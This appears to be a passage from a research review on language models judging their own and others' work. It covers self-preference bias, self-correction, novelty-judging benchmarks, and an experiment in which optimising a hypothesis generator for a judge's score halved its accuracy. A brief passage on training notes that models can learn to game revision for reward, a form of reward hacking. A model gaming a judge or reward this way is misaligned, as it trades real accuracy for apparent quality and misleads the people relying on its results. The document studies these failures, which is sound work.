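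A model may favour its own writing because that writing is predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared models' verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers with people's verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer, the largest gap among eight models. The researchers could not obtain GPT-4's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. But most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and did so about equally whether or not they had written it. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for low-perplexity text would look like a preference for its own writing. Each revision in a loop could then raise the score by replacing a student's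 phrasing with the model's.

This mechanism fits the paraphrasing test well but the essay experiment poorly. GPT-3.5 showed much weaker self-preference than GPT-4 on Wataoka and colleagues' measure, yet it inflated its essay scores more. The copy that did not see the conversation would have favored familiar text just as much. The tasks differ, so self-preference may still have contributed, but something in the conversation must also have affected the scores.

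Self-preference is also easy to overestimate. A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for itself and for others can make a difference in quality look like bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B chose between its own mathematics answer and another, exactly one of which was correct. When it chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

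That 86% may not be self-preference either. A model that gets a hard problem wrong may be unable to recognise a correct solution, even when the wrong answer it is compared with came from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges chose the substitute almost as often as their own answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control, though more remained for some big models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points.

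A wrong hypothesis survives a self-refinement loop whether the model favors its own text or finds the question too hard. Using a different model as the judge removes the preference for its own text, but does little when the question is too hard for both models, because they share the error. Reasoning before the verdict is not a dependable remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced the harmful kind of self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, with their control in place, found inconsistent effects and an increase in some Qwen models.

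Newer judges vary in how much they favour their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images, and found fairly strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro but little in GPT-4o. It also found signs that Qwen models favour one another. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark whose judges grade models including themselves, reached stable conclusions about how the models compare whichever judge it used. A bias too small to change the order of different models could still matter in a revision loop, where the judge compares very similar drafts.

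The effect of conversation history persists in newer models. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found across ten models that a model often rates its work as more correct in the conversation where it produced it than in a fresh one. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against their answer. They changed their answers an average of 7.1 percentage points more often when told in the prompt that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. A model's earlier output can therefore strengthen or weaken its support for an answer, depending on what that output argued.

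Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. On a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, a second review in the same conversation scored 21.7%, worse than the 28.6% for a review in a fresh conversation. However, a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, not significantly different from the fresh review. This was a small test by one author, who later excluded one run because its records could not be verified. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, which may be the study's most useful result.

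### Whether models can correct themselves

Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Chen, Wang and Qu found the same in a later survey. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued that unfair or impractical tests had led researchers to overstate how well models correct themselves. Some reported gains depended on access to the correct answers.

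Later tests suggest that finding the fault is usually harder than fixing it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against checklists averaging ten items, and an answer passed only if it met every item. These are the pass rates for four of the models, before revision and after further attempts, with and without feedback on the items they had missed:

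| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

The last column overstates how well the models did, because the feedback came from the same checklist that determined the grade. A model could meet all ten items and still write an answer that was poor in ways the checklist didn't cover. The difference between the columns is still informative, because when the feedback included half of the missed items, the models mostly fixed those and struggled with the rest.

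More rounds did not solve this. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first answer and used it mostly to confirm what it had already written. Some models did improve without feedback, particularly in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

Self-correction works much better when a model can check its answer step by step. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several tasks, including logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the conditions one by one. One revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76% to 94% correct without making any correct answer wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro went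 from 97% to 100%.

On multiple-choice questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues and there is no single right answer, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at Codenames, so the task alone does not explain the drop.

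Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it was to verify answers in each type of reasoning task. These ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction. Judging by ease of verification, a model could probably catch an arithmetic mistake in a hypothesis, or a prediction that contradicts the proposed mechanism. It has no comparable list of conditions to check when judging whether the hypothesis is new or important.

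A second attempt might help because it gives the model more computation, so *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compared refinement with and without a written critique. The critique helped in most settings, most clearly with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 55.6% to 58.0%. The benefit is small, and mathematics is again a subject in which the model can check its steps.

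Developers can also train models to correct themselves. *AhaPro* (2026) cites SCoRe, which does this with reinforcement learning over several attempts at a problem. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), such methods often use rewards that a program can verify, while others use a language model's verdicts. Verifiable rewards give the model outside feedback during training, and it can then revise without that feedback. Training can also teach a model to game the revision, for example if it earns a reward for each apparent correction. The survey describes one method that scores individual reasoning steps against a rubric to reduce reward hacking through repeated self-correction.

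## How well language models judge novelty and significance

Testing how well a language model judges novelty or significance requires a standard from outside the model, and every available standard is imperfect. Peer reviewers overlook old papers, later citations are influenced by fashion, and experts disagree with one another. Still, tests against these standards use ideas that nobody has revised to raise the model's rating, so any errors they reveal are present before critique and revision begin.

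### Novelty scores from conference reviews

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its peer reviews, and in 2022 and 2023 its reviewers scored each submission for novelty. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, used these scores to build RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas. From 6,410 submissions, they dropped those whose reviewers differed by more than one point, then averaged the remaining scores and converted them to a scale from 1 (everything in the idea already exists) to 5 (highly innovative). A language model summarized each paper's problem, objective and approach. The model being tested reads this summary with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then gives a score and a justification.

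Schopf and Färber tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Of the 277 test ideas, 15 belonged in the lowest category, and no model correctly placed any of them there. Most of the models' ratings were 3 or 4.

The main measure is the macro-averaged F1 score. For each category, F1 combines how often the model is right when it picks that category with the share of the category's ideas that it finds. The macro average gives all five categories equal weight. GPT-5 scored highest, at 17.2 out of 100, but choosing a category at random for every idea would score about 18.5. GPT-5's average error was 0.93 points, compared with 0.86 for a judge that answered 3 every time.

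The justifications were much better than the scores. GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the points that human reviewers made about what was already known, and it invented very few. A model that lists many points will naturally cover more of the reviewers' points. A critic's comments on novelty may therefore be worth reading even when its score is a poor target for optimisation.

ICLR reviewers scored "novelty and significance" together, so a low score may mean that a paper was new but minor. They also read whole papers with results, while the judge sees only a summary. These differences could explain some of the disagreement, but not why the models rarely rate anything as old.

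Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. None beat GPT-5's score, although Gemini 3 Pro did sometimes use the extreme categories. Schopf and colleagues suspect that models form a better estimate of novelty than the number they give. To address this, they first have a model reason about an idea using verbal descriptions of the five categories, without numbers. When the reasoning ends, a small classifier trained on human scores predicts the category from the model's internal activations. The model then writes a justification for that category.

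Across nine open models, this method beat the best rival by an average of 22.3%. But the highest score was only 25.2, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which users of closed models don't have. It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributes. The nine models averaged 20.0 when the classifier read the activations at the first reasoning token, and 22.3 when it read them at the last. Some of the improvement may come from learning how often reviewers use each category, although ordinary fine-tuning on the same scores helped less.

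### The same ideas under different prompts

Agreement with reviewers also depends on the wording of the question. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) used ICLR 2026 reviews to label submissions as novel or less novel. A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth of its research area. Less novel submissions had to meet the opposite conditions. This gave 154 novel and 145 less novel ideas. The language models acting as judges could not have memorised the verdicts, because their training data ended before the submission deadline and the reviews came out after it.

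People mostly use novelty judges on generated ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore built a second set by pairing each novel submission with an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of the research area. They assumed the generated idea was always less novel. A computer science professor compared 30 of these pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong. Without knowing where the ideas came from, the professor chose the human idea every time.

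Six judges compared each pair six times, three times in each order. The standard prompt defined novelty and warned against trivial combinations of known methods. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the human idea in 86.4% of the mixed pairs, a good result. Sternlicht and colleagues also tried two short prompts. One stated that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. The other only asked which idea was novel. These are the judges' accuracies on the mixed pairs, with a tie counting as half right:

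| Judge | Standard prompt | "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | "Which is novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1% | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6% | 82.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 94.8% | 45.8% |

GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs between the two short prompts. For each pair where it changed, at least one verdict must be wrong, whatever the labels are. On pairs of human submissions, the same change of prompt lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. Someone who tested both judges only on human submissions would have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, but it fell below chance on generated ideas.

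The perfect score may overstate how well the judge recognizes novelty. A judge told that reviewers liked one of the ideas could pick the one that resembles a real submission. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 96.1% after Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in a common format, so surface style explains little of its success, but the content could also reveal which ideas were generated.

The pairs are also easy. The human set pairs the best-reviewed submissions with the worst-reviewed, so a judge could do well by recognising general quality. With the standard prompt, the six judges still scored only 74% to 84% on this set. When other models wrote the generated ideas, some judges did worse than chance, but that result is less certain because a stronger generator is more likely to produce an idea that is as novel as the human one.

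Developers also use such judges to decide which of two idea generators is more original. Sternlicht and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas from their own model. Opus 4.5's ideas won 38% of the pairs under the standard prompt and 67% under the prompt that mentioned reviewers, with ties counted as losses.

More computation did not solve the problem. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to low reduced accuracy by at most 7 points and improved it for some judges. Cutting the number of calls per pair from six to two changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Most of the error therefore seems to repeat across calls with the same prompt.

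### Searching the literature

Retrieving related papers did not consistently help the judges, although human reviewers look for earlier papers when they doubt that an idea is new. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five related abstracts for each idea, the largest significant gain was 16 points, but most changes were small and some judges got worse.

To find out why retrieval had turned some of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts into wrong ones, the researchers read ten such cases. One submission combined two known mathematical tools, and its reviewers had praised the combination. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 also considered it a new synthesis. After reading a paper on each tool, the model called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

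GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake with a generated proposal to learn representations of taste and smell from images, language and molecular structure. It had dismissed the proposal as a broad mixture of known components. When given five papers, none of which covered the whole proposal, it judged the idea novel. Its instructions were to judge novelty relative to the papers supplied, which probably encouraged both mistakes.

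Better searching did not clearly help. Sternlicht and colleagues let a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search the web as often as it liked while judging ideas one at a time. Its F1 score was 11 points lower than that of Claude Opus 4.6 given five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. The two setups used different models as well as different searches, so the effect of searching can't be separated from the effect of the model. The search also excluded the six months before the submission deadline, to keep out early versions of the submissions, so it may have missed recent competing work.

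Two tools built to check novelty, one of them from the AI Scientist system, also search the literature before giving a verdict. With the same models, they scored 8 to 29 points lower than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

### Questions that authors pursued

A research question is easier to judge than a full proposal because there is no method to assess. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduces RQ-Bench, built from 746 recent published computer science papers that were well cited for their subfields. Language models extracted each paper's contributions and the gaps it addressed in earlier work, then wrote the questions it had set out to answer, 1,434 in total. People checked 50 of the questions and agreed that the papers addressed them.

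Six models then read the earlier papers behind each question, and each model wrote five questions of its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. When the judges saw the authors' question beside GPT-5.5's five, Gemini rated at least one of the five less obvious than the authors' in 79% of cases, and DeepSeek did in 53%.

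These figures exaggerate the judges' preference, because the best of five questions is compared with a single reference question. If all six questions were equally good and a judge ranked them at random without ties, one of the five would come first 83% of the time.

The comparison with human experts is harder to dismiss. In 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. These are the shares of cases in which each evaluator found one question less obvious than the other:

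| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Picking the best of five should also have helped GPT-5.5 with the experts, unless the choice was unrelated to what they valued. But the experts are not a firm standard either. They agreed in 60% of cases, and given their overall preferences, they would have agreed in about half by chance. The model that worded the study's questions also had the benefit of hindsight, because it knew what the finished paper had contributed, while the generators saw only earlier work.

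The experts found many of the generated questions narrow and too closely tied to one background paper. When asked about this directly, the model judges agreed, rating the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that narrowness largely explains the experts' preferences, but the case-by-case evidence is thin. The question the judges chose as broader was also the one the first expert chose as less obvious in 72% and 76% of cases, but about 65% and 71% would be expected by chance, because the judges and the expert both usually chose the authors' question. For the second expert, the match was no better than chance.

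A measure of textual similarity would not have detected the narrowness. The authors' questions were closer to the background papers in wording and subject than the generated ones were, so a novelty score based on distance from earlier work would have favoured the generated questions.

Sinhahajari and colleagues then removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt that Gemini 3.1 Pro used to write questions. The new questions were broader, and Gemini as judge now rated them as no more tied to their sources than the authors' own questions. But its average originality score fell from 2.39 to 1.90, and its average non-obviousness score from 1.81 to 1.46. Gemini had apparently been giving higher scores for the narrowness that the experts disliked. The experts did not compare the old questions with the new ones, so the broader questions may not have been better in other ways.

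### Papers of the following 30 months

Experts can be wrong about which ideas will matter, and time eventually provides another standard. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 200 ideas on ten AI topics as if the date were June 2023. The model wrote 100 of them with the help of retrieved papers from before that date and 100 without. A program then compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025, and gave every paper an impact score:

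impact = 0.6 × normalised citation count + 0.4 × venue

The citation count runs from 0 to 1, and the venue score is 1 for a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the highest impact score among the papers that closely resemble it, or 0 if no paper does.

With retrieval, 81% of the ideas resembled a later paper, compared with 42% without it, and the average score was 2.5 times as high. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same marks for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10) but rated the ideas written without retrieval as more novel.

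Judged novelty had a correlation of −0.29 with the later-impact score among the ideas written with retrieval, and −0.14 among the others, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The judge's direct predictions of impact had correlations of −0.225 and −0.15, and only the first was significant.

The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several agents, an idea too vague to resemble any later paper. It gave 7.33 to a specific proposal for speeding up image generation, which closely resembled a later paper with 53 citations.

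The main objection to this test is that it rewards conformity. An idea unlike anything other people published scores 0, whether it is worthless or decades ahead of its time. A judge that correctly recognised unusual ideas as novel could therefore produce a negative correlation. Jiang accepts this limitation in order to measure whether an idea anticipates real research. We can learn little from the result about whether the judge recognises novelty, but it is evidence that judged novelty poorly predicts what a field will take up.

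Another problem is that Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months after the supposed present, so the model could have read some of the "future" papers. Jiang nevertheless calls this gap a safety margin. IP-Adapter, a heavily cited paper that Jiang gives as an example of a successful match, appeared in August 2023, within that gap. Retrieval's advantage also depends on how close a match has to be, ranging from 1.1 times with a lenient threshold to 3.8 times with the strictest.

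### Research proposals and expert taste

Significance is the hardest of these qualities to test. *TastyBench*, an early attempt, measured it by how quickly papers gather citations. Models close to the frontier predicted this poorly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citation speed may be a flawed proxy for significance.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) relied on experts instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 for overall quality, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

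The discussions mattered because researchers' first impressions were nearly useless as a standard. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only preferences they were highly confident in. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others happened because someone had misread the proposal.

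For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a single confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. Frontier models matched between 41% and 60% of them, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Each model's margin of error is about 10 points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, but most other models did not.

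One cause of the errors was that the models often judged a proposal by how well it answered its question, although they had the same instructions as the researchers not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of the proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

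Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A low score on this test means that a model's judgments differ from those of a small group of researchers, who may be wrong. They initially spent about six minutes on each proposal, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that they had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers' scores also combine importance with the quality of the research plan, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth the effort.

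### What a loop does with these errors

Judging drafts in a self-refinement loop is harder than most of these tests. Sternlicht and colleagues took their human pairs from opposite ends of a conference's ratings, while a loop compares successive drafts of one idea. The TASTE pairs that answered the same question are closer to what a loop compares, and on those pairs the best model did much worse than chance.

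A judge that rarely gives low scores may give a familiar idea 3 out of 5. Nothing then prompts the loop to discard the idea, and it may use its remaining rounds to polish it. If the loop stops at a score of 4, it may soon accept the idea.

The effect of optimising for judged originality is also hard to predict. RQ-Bench suggests that a loop doing this would make research questions narrower, while Jiang's results suggest that it would favour grand, vague frameworks. The two studies used different judges and different kinds of ideas, so both may be right about their own setting. A builder therefore cannot correct novelty scores with a general rule such as a penalty for ambition.

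Selecting the top-scoring idea could even do harm. If Jiang's correlation of −0.29 held for normally distributed scores, the top-scoring idea out of 100 would, on average, have a later impact about 0.7 standard deviations below the mean. The test is biased towards conformity, so this number shouldn't be taken literally, but under the same assumptions, choosing from more candidates would make the result worse.

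Rescoring the finalists with a reworded prompt can detect some of the judge's errors with little extra compute. If the winner changes, the original score depended partly on the prompt's wording. Even if the winner stays the same, the judge may be making the same mistake under both prompts.

Retrieval can even give the loop a new way to raise its score. If the judge checks whether any single paper contains the whole idea, each component the generator adds makes the idea more likely to pass as new. In the invented example about sleep and colds, a search would quickly find papers on short sleep and immunity. It would probably find none that combined nasal bacteria, a receptor-inducing molecule and late body clocks, so the version with less than a 1% chance of being true would look the most original.

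## Hypotheses optimised for a judge's approval and checked against data

Reviews, citations and expert ratings measure what people think of an idea, not whether it is true. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, novelty ratings only weakly predict whether an idea proves valid. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided this problem by restricting the hypotheses to questions with known answers. Their models proposed hypotheses about two complete tables of experimental results, and a program looked up whether each one was true. This let them optimise a generator for a judge's approval and count how many true hypotheses it still produced.

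### The two tables

Both tables come from machine learning. The first is from *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020), which covers every network in a small family of image classifiers. Each network repeats one small unit, called a cell, which has four nodes joined by six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution (convolutions are learned filters that pass over the image), averaging of neighbouring values, a plain copy, or "none", which removes the edge. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Dong and Yang trained the network built from each cell on three sets of images and recorded its accuracy.

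The second table comes from *HPOBench* (Eggensperger, Müller and colleagues, 2021), a collection designed to let researchers test tuning methods by looking up results instead of training thousands of models. It covers simple neural networks with five settings: depth, width, batch size, initial learning rate and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Eggensperger and colleagues trained each of the 30,000 combinations five times from different random starting points. Yang and Shi used the results for three datasets.

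### How a claim is checked

Every hypothesis names an edit, a condition and a direction. For example, one hypothesis is that setting edge 2 to a 3×3 convolution helps less when edge 0 is "none". This sounds almost certain, because edge 0 is the only route into the node where edge 2 begins, and without it the convolution receives no information about the image.

To check the claim, the program takes the 12,500 cells in which edge 2 is not already a 3×3 convolution and looks up how much the edit changes each cell's accuracy. It then computes

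d = (average change where edge 0 is "none") − (average change in the other cells)

The first average covers 2,500 cells and the second covers 10,000. A claim about this table is true if d has the stated sign and a size of at least 2 percentage points on all three image sets. Here d is −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57, so the claim is false because the size of d on the first image set falls 0.07 points short.

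The rule is strict, but Yang and Shi set it before they generated any hypotheses. Under this rule, 198 of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201 (11%) count as true. For HPOBench, where the threshold is 0.5 points, 41 of 296 claims (14%) do.

The generators were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When Yang and Shi simply asked a model for ten hypotheses it believed, which they call direct generation, between 69% and 90% were true. The models evidently learned a lot about such networks in training, and their training data may have included text about these tables, since both tables are public.

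### Optimising the instructions for a judge

Some research agents keep a change only if it improves a measured result. Yang and Shi instead hid the table from the optimisation and used a judge's score. They revised the generator's harness, the instructions and workflow around the model, rather than individual hypotheses. A harness determines whether the model retrieves background material, which roles it plays, whether it challenges its own ideas, how many drafts it writes and how it chooses among them. It also contains a strategy of up to 150 words.

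Opus acted as both optimiser and judge. In each of three rounds, it proposed three new harnesses, and Sonnet ran each one six times on NAS-Bench-201. The judge scored the hypotheses for novelty and quality, each from 1 to 10. The best harness of the round replaced the current one if its average total score was higher. Nine candidates is very little optimisation pressure compared with the thousands in best-of-n experiments.

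The winning harness had the generator play a gap finder, an innovator and a critic, and told it to negate common assumptions. The generator drafted 20 hypotheses and kept 10. Yang and Shi then ran this harness 24 more times with each generator on each table, without adapting it. These are the average results, with the judge's total on a scale from 2 to 20:

| Table | Generator | Precision, direct | Precision, optimised | Relative fall | Judge's total, direct | Judge's total, optimised |
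|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet | 79% | 43% | 46% | not scored | not scored |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus | 87% | 28% | 68% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT | 69% | 26% | 62% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench | Sonnet | 82% | 43% | 48% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| HPOBench | Opus | 90% | 42% | 53% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| HPOBench | GPT | 89% | 35% | 61% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

The judge's score rose in all five pairs that Yang and Shi scored at the time, and in the remaining pair when they had its runs judged later. The gains were small, between 0.3 and 1.8 points, while precision fell by about half or more. Nearly nine in ten of Opus's hypotheses about NAS-Bench-201 were true with direct generation, compared with fewer than three in ten with the optimised harness. The optimised harness also used six to seven times as many tokens.

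Before these runs, Yang and Shi had predicted in writing that precision would fall. The fall did not depend on the strict truth rule, since precision dropped by more than a fifth for every generator under all eleven definitions of truth they tried across the two tables.

### A taste for the unobvious

The strategy Opus wrote explains much of the fall. It banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious". In the first, the condition is about the same setting that the edit changes, for example that a convolution on edge 2 helps more if edge 2 is currently "none". Such claims mostly mean that replacing something weak helps more than replacing something strong. In the second, the condition leaves the edited part unused, as in the example with edge 0.

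These were also the kinds of claim most often true. The table below shows how common true claims are within each type on NAS-Bench-201, and how often each generator proposed that type:

| Condition | True, of all possible claims | Sonnet, direct | Sonnet, optimised | Opus, direct | Opus, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns the edited edge itself | 27.5% | 68% | 3% | 31% | 0% |
| Removes another edge | 17.3% | 28% | 23% | 67% | 17% |
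| Anything else | 6.7% | 3% | 74% | 3% | 82% |

The middle row did not fall to zero because removing another edge does not always leave the edited edge unused.

Before the optimisation began, the judge already tended to rate hypotheses as more novel when other models gave them a lower probability. The correlation across 72 earlier runs was −0.58. The judge's quality rating had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of true hypotheses, so it gave some indication of truth. But the optimiser only had to raise the sum of the two ratings, and it found a way to do this through novelty, turning a moderate tendency in the novelty ratings into a written ban in the generator's instructions.

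The harness also instructed the generator to favour hypotheses on which an informed expert "could plausibly bet on either direction", which probably lowered precision further. The effect can be higher, lower or not meaningfully different, so an expert who considers higher and lower equally likely can give each a probability of at most 50%. Unless the generator knew more than the expert, following this instruction would limit its precision to about half.

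The same thing happened to the invented hypothesis about sleep and colds, which became less obvious and less likely to be true with each revision. A list of true ideas that experts already find obvious would be of little use to them. But the judge could not look up which of the unobvious hypotheses were true, so nothing in its score made up for their being less likely to be true.

### Other explanations for the fall

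The ban on obvious claims does not fully explain the lower accuracy under the optimised harness, because the harness also made the generators less accurate on the kind of claim it allowed. On HPOBench, direct generation produced enough claims of this kind for a fair comparison. Of these, 80% were true for Sonnet, 96% for Opus and 82% for GPT. Under the optimised harness, the figures were 43%, 42% and 35%. This drop fits the harness's instruction to prefer claims that could go either way.

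On NAS-Bench-201, the two causes are harder to separate because the 24 direct runs contained only eight claims in the "anything else" category from Sonnet, six from Opus and none from GPT. Among claims about removing another edge, precision fell from 65% to 49% for Sonnet and from 89% to 52% for Opus, but barely changed for GPT.

Persuasive writing could also have raised the judge's scores. Each hypothesis came with a sentence explaining why it might be true, and the optimised strategy included an instruction to name a mechanism there. Yang and Shi removed these sentences and had Opus judge all 288 runs again. Opus still scored the optimised hypotheses clearly higher in four of the six pairs, because of their novelty rather than their quality. Restoring the sentences in a repeat added about 1.2 points to the gain for Sonnet and Opus on HPOBench, but the gain for GPT on NAS-Bench-201 had been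 larger without them. The explanations raised scores in some cases, but most of the gain came from the claims themselves.

The repeat also showed that the judge was noisy. The correlation between a run's first and second scores ranged from −0.22 to 0.62 across the groups of 24 runs. The averages were fairly stable, but a self-refinement loop that scores each draft only once would be acting mostly on noise.

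Yang and Shi then used GPT-6 Astra, from a different company, as a second judge. In all six pairs, it rated the optimised hypotheses about one point higher for novelty and between half a point and one point lower for quality, so its total rose by only 0 to 0.33 points. Its novelty scale was also coarse, with 134 of the 144 direct sets scoring 2 and 137 of the 144 optimised sets scoring 3. Still, a developer who looked at the quality ratings separately from the total would have seen a warning sign.

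Sternlicht and colleagues found that novelty judges are generally unreliable, but this failure could have happened without a mistake about novelty. Both judges may have been right that the new hypotheses were less obvious.

### How far the result extends

The result concerns one harness from one run of the optimiser. Its effect carried over to other generators and another table, but other judge-optimised harnesses may not have the same effect. Another run might have produced a strategy that raised the quality rating instead. Opus was the optimiser, the judge and one of the generators, so self-preference may have affected some of the scores.

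Hypotheses about two settings of a neural network are also much simpler than most scientific ideas. Jiang had warned that optimising idea generators against judges could produce ideas that sound impressive but are empty. Claims in this experiment had a fixed form that made vagueness impossible, so the harness produced specific false claims instead. In an ordinary research proposal, a generator could produce either empty ideas or specific false claims.

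By contrast, some evidence suggests that a model's judgement can lead a search towards what scientists went on to publish. *MOOSE-Chem2* (2025) describes a system that searches for the chemistry hypotheses GPT-4o-mini judges best. Experts had extracted the real hypotheses from chemistry papers published after the model's training data ended, and the system recovered more of their content than simpler methods did. But the measure was recall, the share of the real hypothesis that the generated one contains, which does not fall when a hypothesis adds wrong details. Yang and Shi measured precision, which falls when a generator adds false claims.

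### Drafting 30 claims and keeping 10

Another harness improved Sonnet's hypotheses without any outside feedback. Sonnet drafted 30 claims in one call, then chose 10 of them in a second call that contained only a description of NAS-Bench-201, the drafts and a selection rule. The rule was to keep claims that Sonnet considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%.

To measure the improvement, Yang and Shi asked a panel of other models, Haiku and Opus, how likely every possible claim was to be true. They adjusted these probabilities statistically to fit the true answers across the whole table. A run's score is then

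R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's adjusted probability. A true claim that the panel gives a 70% chance adds 0.3, and a false one subtracts 0.7. A score above zero means that more claims were true than the panel expected. Yang and Shi call this excess truth.

These are the averages over 24 runs for each method:

| Method | Precision | Excess truth |
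|---|---|---|
| Ten claims in one call | 79% | 1.10 |
| Draft 30, keep 10 by the rule | 83% | 2.87 |
| Draft 30, keep the 10 most likely to be true | 82% | 0.91 |

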